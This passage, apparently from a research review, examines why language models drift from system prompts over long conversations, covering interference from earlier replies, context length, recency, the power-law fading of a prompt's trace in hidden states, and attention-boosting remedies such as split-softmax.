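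*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that uses UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and three rounds later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched to t-SNE but kept a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed, so that reply had interfered even though the new instruction was clear.

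Huang and colleagues also tested four models on real conversations. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the new answers were often better than those written with the full history and about 25% shorter, partly because the models repeated themselves less. But the summaries also shortened the context, so these differences could come from the change in content, the change in length, or both.

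Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of the replies' content from that of their length. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. In a set of 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 0.068, so the damage came from the content.

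The replies weren't always harmful. Across 2,973 conversations, removing their content raised scores by only 0.027 on average. It helped most in tasks that required commands to software tools (a gain of 0.223), but it lowered scores in coding tasks by 0.133 and in one model, DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.149. These exceptions limit a general claim in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which describes the harm as an inequality that holds on average:

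$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is everything the user has written and $A_{t-1}$ is all the model's earlier replies. A model halfway through writing a program probably needs access to the code it has already written.

Li, Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The benefit had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the final message (−0.005). If recency decided everything, replacing the latest replies should have helped most. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the model also rewrote every later reply, so replacing an early reply changed more of the conversation. In Qwen3-14B, how much attention a reply received didn't predict whether replacing it would help.

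### Length without distracting content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened the input while keeping the relevant content the same. They put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in solving them had fallen by 24.2%.

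Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, change | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
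| School maths problems | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Write code | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Masked filler can't distract the model or dilute its attention, so the likely cause is the greater distance between the facts and the question. Another version of the experiment put blank spaces before the facts and kept the facts next to the question, so the distance stayed the same but the softmax included the spaces. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. Distance and extra tokens can therefore each lower accuracy even without a competing message.

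The masked test may exaggerate the effect of distance, because such gaps never appeared in the models' training. On the coding task, Llama lost 50% with masked filler and 19.4% with visible spaces, so the amount of text it had to ignore was probably not the only problem. Larger commercial models also did better with blank spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes in the addition task at any length. On the maths problems at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6.

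These results seem to conflict with Liu's 2026 experiments, where 32,000 tokens of random words barely affected a small model's recall of a secret code. But Liu's model only had to find a fact, whereas Du and colleagues' models had to find facts and reason with them. Following a system prompt also takes more than finding it, so a longer context could weaken an instruction's effect even when the model can still recite it.

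### Early answers against later messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025) provide the best evidence against a pure recency account in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 task instructions into pieces. In one, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how quickly they melt. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message lowered it by only about 5%, so the splitting hadn't lost much information.

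The models often answered too soon, filled the gaps with guesses and kept relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts. In maths and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems where the models guessed early may differ from the rest. The answers also kept getting longer, and even correct programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote when they had the whole task from the start.

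Conversations in which the user restated the whole task in the final message are a better test. The table compares them with cases where the model received the same list of requirements and no earlier conversation.

| Model | Pieces over several turns | Pieces, then the whole task restated | Whole task in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

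Restating the task helped, so recency has some effect, but the latest message doesn't completely override the earlier conversation. In both of the last two columns, the latest message contained everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower with the earlier conversation included.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' poor performance in multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of ability. That fits the models' early guesses, but it doesn't explain why stating the full task at the end doesn't fully restore performance.

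One of the six tasks shows how strong the preference for recent text is. The user added documents at every turn, and the model updated a summary with citations. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn and 8% to those from the second or third turn. Equal use would give each turn 12.5%. The models also favoured documents from the first turn, which is consistent with the position curves in the previous section.

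Leins and colleagues' experiment with ADHD personas comes closer to testing the same instruction early and late. The persona was always at the start, and in some conversations the researchers temporarily inserted a second copy just before a reply. In conversations with three insertions, the measured symptom score rose by 0.8 points on average over stretches that included an insertion and fell by 5.2 over the others. The same words had more effect close to the reply, but the second copy also doubled the number of persona tokens, and the stretches without one included the steep decline at the start of the conversation.

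Neither experiment gives the model conflicting instructions. *Harness-IF* did that for coding agents, and found that the user's instruction didn't outrank the system prompt even though it came later. A stricter test would give a model an instruction to answer in French and a later one to answer in German, then reverse the order. Both instructions would need the same role label, since otherwise the result could depend on who gave each instruction rather than when.

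### Does attention lack control over interference?

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that transformers lack executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal while suppressing a habitual response. Their evidence comes from the Stroop task, a psychological test in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People find this hard because they read the word automatically.

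The researchers showed models images of such lists. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus news release about the version published in 2026, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 mismatched words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held up until 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When a list also included words that matched their ink, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero.

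The collapse is good evidence of interference, because the models failed only when a strong habit competed with the instruction. Longer lists alone can't explain that pattern. The published abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that accuracy stayed excellent when the word matched its ink colour, and that the models could read the words almost perfectly. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they were also nearly perfect at naming the colour of strings of X's.

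The evidence that the architecture is the cause is weaker. Patel and colleagues compared transformers with people, not with another type of network. Patel told Dolan that more training would probably let models handle longer lists, though he expects the skill to be specific to the task. *CogBattery* (2026), which includes a text version of the Stroop task, also found far more interference in models than in people. On mismatched trials, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%. But in models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was only about 9 percentage points. If the limit came from attention itself, it shouldn't shrink that much in larger models.

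Copying could also explain why longer lists are harder. Each time the model reads a word instead of naming its colour, it adds another example of reading to its answer. In a mixed list, even correct answers for matching words look like reading, because the word and colour are the same. Replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones partway through the list would test this explanation.

Interference may also occur after attention has located the right information. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested models on the N-back task, in which they see a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter $N$ positions earlier. In all three model families tested, the attention heads responsible for the task attended to the right letter on most of the matches the model missed, although Gong and Zhang had suspected in *Self-Attention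 Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that self-attention itself was the limit. Sharpening attention hardly helped, while suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly all conditions.

If instructions work the same way, an attention head could find "French" in the system prompt and the model could still answer in English, because information from the English messages outweighs it later in the model's computation. Measuring attention to the prompt wouldn't reveal this failure.

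A system prompt also competes with habits the model learned in training. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), prompts gave a familiar word a new meaning, and the word's usual meaning interfered with the new one in all 11 open-weight model settings. On the study's log-probability scale, interference averaged 3.15 when the new meaning was a rule in a game and 1.75 when it was part of a technical document. A system prompt that opposes a strong habit therefore faces competition starting with the first reply, and each reply that follows the habit adds an example of it to the context.

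### When the latest message should win

Following the latest message is often correct. If a user asks for a poem and then for a recipe, the model should write the recipe. Hong and colleagues distinguish requests for the current task from instructions that apply to all later replies. "Summarize this article in 200 words" applies only to the summary, but "Keep all future answers under 200 words" still applies when the topic changes.

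Whether a reply breaks the system prompt depends on who may change an instruction as well as on the instruction's scope. If the prompt says "answer in French unless the user asks for another language" and the user writes "please switch to English", an English reply follows the prompt. If the prompt says "answer only in French", the same reply breaks it. If the user writes in English without asking for a switch, an English reply breaks both versions. A test that counts English replies without checking for these differences will group replies that follow a user's request with replies caused by drift.

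Some earlier results are ambiguous for this reason. In Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task, the user asked for a more casual tone than the system prompt allowed. A casual reply could mean that the prompt had lost influence, or that the model would have followed the user over the prompt at any point in the conversation.

Comparing the same message at two points would tell these apart. Let $F_n$ be the probability that the model follows the system prompt when a given user message arrives in round $n$. The drift is then

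$$\text{drift}(n) = F_1 - F_n$$

Suppose the system prompt rules out a casual tone and the user asks for one. If the model follows the prompt 20% of the time whether the request comes in round 1 or round 30, it favors the user's request over the prompt, but it hasn't drifted. If compliance falls from 90% in round 1 to 20% in round 30, the prompt has lost influence over that choice. This comparison is valid only if the conversation in between doesn't change the correct answer, for example by giving the model permission to drop the rule.

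## How fast does the prompt's trace disappear from the model's internal state?

In the deeper layers of small trained models, a prompt's trace shrinks to about a quarter of its size each time the text after it grows tenfold. Xiang found this by tracking the prompt offset, the difference between a model's hidden states when the same text follows two different prompts. The trace fades faster in trained models than in untrained ones, probably because training weakens relay. Some properties of a prompt, such as its language, remain easy to recognise late in a text because each new word continues the words before it.

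### How the trace shrinks

Xiang used 400 pairs of prompts, each prompt about a sentence long. In 100 pairs, the two prompts differed by one word. The others paired a sentence with a paraphrase, a French translation or an unrelated sentence. Xiang followed both prompts in each pair with the same eight Wikipedia passages and compared the hidden states at increasing distances from the prompt, up to 1,024 tokens in Pythia models and 2,048 in Qwen2.5 models. Pythia is a family of research models whose developers published copies from many stages of training.

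A prompt is readable from the hidden state only if the offset stands out from the variation that the passages themselves cause. Xiang therefore measured a signal, the squared size of the part of the offset that all eight passages share, and noise, the variance of the hidden states between passages. If $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt, then roughly

$$\text{signal} \propto t^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \text{noise} \propto t^{-2\beta}$$

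The signal is the square of the offset, so the offset shrinks as $t^{-\alpha}$. In trained models the noise hardly changed with distance ($\beta$ was close to 0), so $\alpha$ alone determines how quickly the prompt becomes unreadable. The table shows how much of the trace remains for different values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | After 10 times as much text | After 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 40% |
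| 0.35 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

An $\alpha$ of 1 corresponds to pure dilution, the rate at which a short prompt's share of attention falls when attention is uniform. The next table gives the measured $\alpha$ before and after training, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.66 |
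| Pythia-1b | 0.73 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.33 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (trained only) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ falls steadily with depth in untrained models, from about 0.5 to about 0.2. In trained models it levels off at roughly 0.55 to 0.7. These values are averages over the whole range of distances, and in the trained Qwen models the decline slowed towards the end of that range. In one early layer, Xiang traced this slowing to oscillating attention, which rotary encoding probably causes.

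Under a power law, most of the trace disappears early. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and every round adds the same amount of text. From round 1 to round 2, the text doubles and the trace shrinks by 34%, but from round 20 to round 21 the trace shrinks by only 3%. If behaviour followed the same curve, drift would seem to level off after 20 rounds even though the trace was still shrinking. Researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake this levelling off for the equilibrium that Dongre and colleagues proposed.

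A bigger change between two prompts left a bigger trace at the start but had little effect on how fast the trace faded. In the deepest measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. The traces of paraphrases (0.59) and translations (0.65) faded a little more slowly.

Different kinds of system prompt may start with traces of very different sizes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared hidden states with and without 20 short system prompts in 17 instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts clearly changed the hidden states in 50% of layers on average, and safety prompts in only 7%. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a trace that starts five times smaller fades to any given level after about a fifteenth as much text. But the study used ordinary questions, so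 a rule about refusing harmful requests had little to change. It also tested only single questions, so it did not measure how fast the traces fade.

### The no-hair theorem

Xiang also proved that the trace must eventually vanish if the later text stays the same. The result is named after the no-hair theorem in physics, which states that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

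The proof covers transformers that normalise the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward step, use softmax attention over all earlier tokens, and use rotary position encoding or none. It also requires the logits to have an upper limit, which the normalisation guarantees, and the hidden states entering the normalisation to stay above some minimum size. Normalising divides by that size, so a tiny divisor would turn a small difference between the two runs into a large one. Xiang found that the second condition held on texts of about 1,000 tokens, though with a small margin in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The proof doesn't cover ALiBi, linear attention or sliding windows, so it doesn't apply to Gemma 3, gpt-oss or Kimi K3.

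Let $\delta_l(i)$ be the length of the offset at layer $l$, at the $i$-th token after the prompt. Before the first layer it is zero, because the same tokens follow both prompts. Each layer can then increase it only by a limited amount:

$$\delta_l(i) \le K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(i) + K_2\,\bar\delta_{l-1}(i) + K_3\,\frac{P}{i}$$

Here $P$ is the length of the prompt, $\bar\delta_{l-1}(i)$ is the average offset of the first $i$ tokens after the prompt, and the three constants depend only on the model. The first term is the offset the token already had in the layer below, the second is relay, and the third is the direct path, which shrinks through dilution.

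In layer 1 there is nothing to relay, so the offset is at most a constant times $P/i$. In layer 2, relay contributes the average of $P/j$ over all the tokens so far. Since $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1i$ grows like $\ln i$, this average is about $P \ln i / i$. Each further layer adds one more factor of the logarithm. After $L$ layers and $t$ tokens, the bound is

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

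For very long texts, the offset behaves like $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$, which goes to zero because $t$ eventually outgrows any power of $\log t$.

However, the theorem doesn't predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 over one or two thousand tokens, so they neither support nor contradict it. The constant $C_L$ can grow exponentially with depth and includes the same enormous factor that makes the dilution lemma uninformative in trained networks. The shape of the bound is little help either. For a 12-layer model, the bound at 1,000 tokens falls as if $\alpha$ were 0.42, and this effective exponent would reach 0.9 only after more than $10^{42}$ tokens.

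For untrained networks, Xiang has a more useful description. In a simplified model, every head attends uniformly and each layer multiplies what it collects by a fixed gain $g_l$:

$$\delta_l(i) = \delta_{l-1}(i) + \frac{g_l}{P+i}\Big(P + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\delta_{l-1}(j)\Big)$$

For a 30-token prompt and a gain of 0.66 in the first two layers (the value Xiang fitted to untrained Pythia-1b), the offset in layer 1 shrinks 67-fold as the text grows from 60 to 6,000 tokens. In layer 2 it shrinks only 33-fold because relay preserves part of it. More layers mean more relay, so $\alpha$ falls with depth in untrained networks. With one gain per layer, the model closely matched the curves of all 15 layers that Xiang measured in untrained Pythia-1b. It failed in the first layers of untrained Qwen, and Xiang has no equivalent model for trained networks.

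### Direct path and relay

To find out which route carries the trace, Xiang measured how much each one adds to the offset. The table shows the results for layer 11 of Pythia-160m. The last row gives relay's share of the squared offset at the greatest distance.

| | Untrained | Step 512 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ of the whole offset | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| $\alpha$ of the direct path | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
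| $\alpha$ of relay | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Relay's share at long range | 97% | 88% | 53% |

In the untrained network, relay hardly fades. Every token takes in an average of the tokens before it, which already contain some of the prompt, so the average barely changes as the text grows. By step 512 of training, relay fades much faster and the trace no longer has a long tail.

Two other changes in the same model may explain why training weakens relay. First, attention became less even. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, layer 12 fell from 0.95 to 0.54 between steps 128 and 512. A head that concentrates on a few tokens no longer collects the faint trace in all the others. Second, the direction of the offset came to depend on the text. In untrained Pythia the offset points the same way whatever passage follows, so the contributions of many tokens add up, but in trained models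 the direction varies between passages, so they could partly cancel. Xiang didn't test either explanation separately.

At the end of training, the whole offset fades faster than either of its parts, which can happen because the two parts point in partly opposite directions. Suppose the direct path contributes 10 and relay contributes −4, for a total of 6. After ten times as much text, with exponents of 0.4 and 0.2, the contributions fall to 4.0 and −2.5. The total is then 1.5, a quarter of what it was, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.6. Xiang therefore considers only the total reliable at this stage. The evidence that training weakens relay comes mostly from the early checkpoints. In the finished model, relay still fades faster than it did before training, but more slowly than at step 512.

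Relay can carry useful information in trained models too. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes an experiment that blocked the answer token's attention to the question in every text layer. This changed the model's answer, but the model still answered, because the tokens between the question and the answer already contained some of the question's content.

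### When faster fading begins

The Pythia checkpoints show when the change happens. The table gives $\alpha$ in Pythia-160m for the same 400 prompt pairs at each stage.

| Training step | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 256 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
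| 143,000 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The deeper layers changed between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training text. Attention sinks came later. Up to step 1,000, the first token received at most 0.3% of attention in every layer Xiang checked, and at step 4,000 it received 3% in layer 7. The first layer's preference for nearby text also appeared only after step 1,000, so neither it nor the sinks can have started the faster fading in this model.

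Sinks could still affect the trace later in training, but Pythia-160m is a poor model for studying that. Even at the end of training, the first token gets only 5% to 10% of attention in its deeper layers, far less than in the larger models where researchers have studied sinks.

### Coherent text and shuffled text

Xiang ruled out language itself as the basic cause of the power law, even though the statistical links between words in ordinary text also weaken roughly as a power of their distance. Untrained networks, which have learned nothing about language, already showed a gradual decline of this kind. When Xiang shuffled the sentences in the Wikipedia passages, the exponents of untrained Pythia-160m changed by no more than 0.01.

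In trained models, the order of the sentences affected how fast the trace faded. In the deepest measured layer of Pythia-1b, $\alpha$ for a one-word change was 0.60 with coherent text and 0.48 with shuffled text. At those rates, ten times as much text would leave 25% of the trace if coherent and 33% if shuffled. The difference was smaller in Pythia-160m (0.69 against 0.61) and at most 0.06 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Shuffling hardly changed $\alpha$ in the first four layers of the trained Pythia models.

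Xiang suggests that coherent text displaces the prompt by giving the deeper layers relevant recent material to attend to. This fits the experiments in which related passages drew far more attention away from a target than filler did, although Xiang didn't measure competition directly. In a real conversation, coherent messages could displace the prompt in the same way, but unlike the Wikipedia passages, they may also concern the prompt's subject and so produce queries that match it.

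### A small trace is not an erased one

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different inputs almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, which seems at first to contradict all of this. This holds when training starts from random weights, and ordinary training preserves it. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with the same final state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to output probabilities.

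The two results are compatible, because the proof requires only that the difference isn't exactly zero, and a power law never reaches zero. The 5 billion pairs were also an easier case than a faded prompt, because they were texts sampled at random rather than texts with different openings and the same long ending. Nikolaou and colleagues did recover whole texts from hidden states without error, but their method uses the hidden states of all the tokens, including the prompt's.

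Rounding can erase a difference that exists in theory. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that the final states of certain pairs of texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. They gave Gemma 7B a row of ones and the same row with one more digit. At around 50 digits, the difference between the two final states was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. Below that limit, a model can't respond differently to the two texts. The 50-digit figure doesn't apply to system prompts, which come at the start, because these texts differed at the end. But the lower-precision formats common in deployed models could lose a faint trace sooner than the 32-bit numbers Xiang used.

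A trace can become too weak to detect long before rounding matters. After 512 tokens, a linear classifier could still detect a one-character change to the prompt in untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, but not in the trained model.

### How a language outlives its trace

All of Xiang's offset measurements keep the later text the same, but when a model writes freely, its own words can carry the prompt's influence forward. To test for this influence, Xiang had Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m continue three short story openings and several variants of each, 32 times per prompt. Xiang then used a classifier to predict which of two prompts had produced a short stretch of the text, based only on which tokens occurred in it.

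After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But it could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where chance was 50%. Inside Pythia, the trace of the prompt's language faded almost as fast as that of a single changed word. From layer 3 onwards, $\alpha$ was 0.54 to 0.65 for the language, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the changed word.

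The text stays in French because each French word makes the next one more likely to be French. A detail such as rain in Paris isn't reinforced this way, because the story can continue without mentioning the weather again. Even so, 4 to 11 of the 32 Qwen continuations of each opening switched language, mostly to Chinese, the model's usual language in these tests.

This test is easier than a real system prompt because its prompts were written in a particular language instead of instructing the model to use one. When an English instruction tells the model to answer only in French, there is no French text to support it at first, and a user who writes in English puts more English between the model's French replies in every round. The test also used only three openings, which is a very small sample.

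For any given text so far, the theorem limits how much the prompt can still change the probabilities of the next token. That limit shrinks roughly as $1/t$, but the sum of $1/t$ over an unlimited number of tokens is infinite, so many tiny direct effects could add up to a large one. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the text carries all of the prompt's late influence.

Experiments with free conversations can't separate the prompt's direct effect on the hidden states from the effect of the model's own earlier replies. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 personas to three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded hidden states just before the models' replies, over 15 turns. They then used a linear classifier to identify the persona from these states. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing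 and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. The hidden states therefore still carried information about the persona, but the models had already written earlier replies in that persona, so the classifier may have detected the style of those replies rather than a trace of the original prompt.

### The effect on output probabilities

The experiment with animal poems by Marklová and colleagues applies the same idea to the model's output, since the poem stays the same while the prompt before it changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, they described the average gap between a request to write the poem and a request to rate it with this curve:

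$$\text{gap}(x) = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

Here $x$ is the token's position in the poem, from 10 to 100. The first term halves every 84 tokens, and the second is a constant floor. A power law has no fixed half-life, because its decline slows as the text grows.

Exponential decay and a power law are hard to tell apart over 100 tokens. On the fitted exponential curve, the gap halves between token 10 and token 100, as it would under a power law with an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. They would differ clearly at 1,000 tokens, where the exponential curve has reached its floor of 0.0016 and the power law still leaves a gap of about 0.010. The floor is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.017. With other wordings of the two requests, the half-life ranged from about 12 to 77 tokens.

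With the first pair of prompts, the gap was about 3.5 times as large as the one produced by rewording alone, but over 12 combinations of each kind it was only 1.8 times as large. The narrowing of the gap over the course of a poem may also overstate the loss of influence. If the poem gets easier to predict as it goes on, the model will give the next word a high probability under both prompts, and the gap will narrow even if the prompt still affects the less predictable words.

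Instruction tuning may make a difference here. The gap persisted in only two models, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both are instruction-tuned. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is also instruction-tuned, behaved like the two models that aren't, so the pattern doesn't hold across all three.

### A few positions can matter most

An average over many tokens can hide the few places where an early token still has a strong effect. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found such places in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to run much longer than reasoning that begins with "First" or "To". The researchers took existing solutions to school maths problems, replaced only the first token of the reasoning, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue.

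That one token still had a large effect. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing a long-winded opening with "To" cut the remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit hadn't simply disrupted the model's reasoning.

The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference in next-token probabilities between the two openings. These positions also tended to attend more to the first reasoning token than other positions did. When Liu and colleagues blocked that attention at the sensitive positions, the difference in length between the "First" and "Okay" outputs shrank by 51% to 96%. Much of the first token's influence therefore came from later positions attending to it directly.

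A system prompt might work the same way. If, at the start of each reply, the model still attends strongly to an instruction to answer in French, it may keep answering in French even when the prompt's average trace elsewhere is small. Xiang's method would tend to miss such moments, because it averages over windows of 16 tokens and measures only the part of the offset that different passages share.

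### Small models without chat training

Xiang's exponents may not apply well to the chatbots people use. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the models in the offset measurements had chat training. Ordinary pretraining nearly doubled $\alpha$ in the deepest layers of Pythia, so further training on conversations could easily change it again. Developers also train chat models to follow system prompts, which might strengthen the direct path, relay or both.

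The prompts were ordinary sentences, not instructions, and the passages after them were on other subjects. It probably mattered less that people had written those passages. In a preliminary run, text that the model generated from the prompt gave the same $\alpha$ to within 0.1.

The offset also includes every difference between two hidden states, whether or not it affects what the model does. Just after "answer only in French" or "answer only in German", part of the offset may only reflect which word came last, and losing that part would do no harm. The part that selects the reply's language could fade faster or more slowly than the whole offset. Xiang's exponents describe the whole offset, so they can't be converted directly into a rate of instruction drift.

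## Is falling attention a cause of drift or only a companion?

Models follow a system prompt better when researchers increase their attention to it, but this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, because the increase could help even if the prompt had never lost any attention. Experiments that cut attention or copy it from one run to another could test causation more directly, but researchers have mostly used them to study other problems.

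### Split-softmax

After measuring drift in 2024, Li and colleagues tried to reduce it with a method they called split-softmax. It changes the attention weights after the softmax, using the prompt's current share of attention, $\pi$:

$$a'_{tj} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, a_{tj} & \text{for tokens of the prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, a_{tj} & \text{for all later tokens} \end{cases}$$

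The prompt's share of attention changes from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and the weights still sum to one. Setting $k$ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give the prompt more attention. For example, if the prompt has 4% of a head's attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. Each prompt token's weight grows fivefold, and each later token keeps 83% of its weight.

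Split-softmax has the same effect as adding one number $b$ to the logit of every prompt token:

$$b = \ln\frac{\pi^k}{1-\pi^k} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, $b$ is about 1.8. If the prompt still had 25% of the attention, $b$ would be only 1.1, so the boost gets stronger as the prompt loses attention. The boost slows the loss but doesn't stop it. With $k$ at 0.5, the prompt's share falls tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

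Li and colleagues applied the method to every attention head, including those that don't attend to the instruction. The method has very little effect in a head with a strong attention sink, if the sink counts as part of the prompt. When the prompt already receives 92% of the attention, setting $k$ to 0.5 raises its share to 96%, and most of the gain goes to the sink.

### Three methods at the same cost

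Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods in LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\log \hat p = \log p_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,\big(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}\big)$$

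At $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary model, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect.

All three methods can make a model worse at other things. Li and colleagues measured this decline by asking questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, partway through a conversation. When they compared the methods at equal losses on MMLU, split-softmax matched or beat the others on adherence averaged over the conversation. The test used only five system prompts, one from each category of their benchmark, in 20 ordered pairs.

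Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round, but the benefit didn't last. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late in it.

Repeating the system prompt works better than split-softmax late in a conversation, but this doesn't show that distance or recency matters more than dilution. Repetition does put the prompt close to the next reply, but each copy also adds prompt tokens. Regular repetition can therefore hold the prompt's total share of attention steady, while under split-softmax that share keeps falling.

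Classifier-free guidance doesn't change attention, so its success in the first round shows that adherence can improve without more attention to the prompt. Guidance can only magnify the difference the prompt still makes to the output, which may be why the benefit faded. Suppose a model must choose between French and English, and the chance of French is 60% with the prompt and 30% without it. With $\gamma = 2$, guidance raises the chance from 60% to 84%. If the prompt later makes a difference of only five points, 35% against 30%, guidance raises the chance from 35% to 40%. This pattern fits any cause that weakens the prompt's effect on the output.

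### Cancelling dilution

Xiang designed a boost to cancel dilution specifically. When the context holds $n$ tokens and the prompt holds $P$, the boost adds this amount to the logit of every prompt token except the first:

$$b = s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

At full strength ($s = 1$), it multiplies each prompt token's weight relative to later text by $n/P$, which is 100 for a 30-token prompt in a 3,000-token context. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share would rise from 1% to about half and stay there as the text grew.

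Xiang measured how this changed the prompt's trace in the hidden states of Pythia-160m. The table gives the decay exponent $\alpha$ in layer 11, where a higher $\alpha$ means the trace fades faster. For the last column, Xiang fitted a separate strength for each head, aiming to stop its attention to a typical prompt token from falling.

| Stage of training | No boost | Same boost in every head | Boost fitted to each head |
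|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Step 512 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
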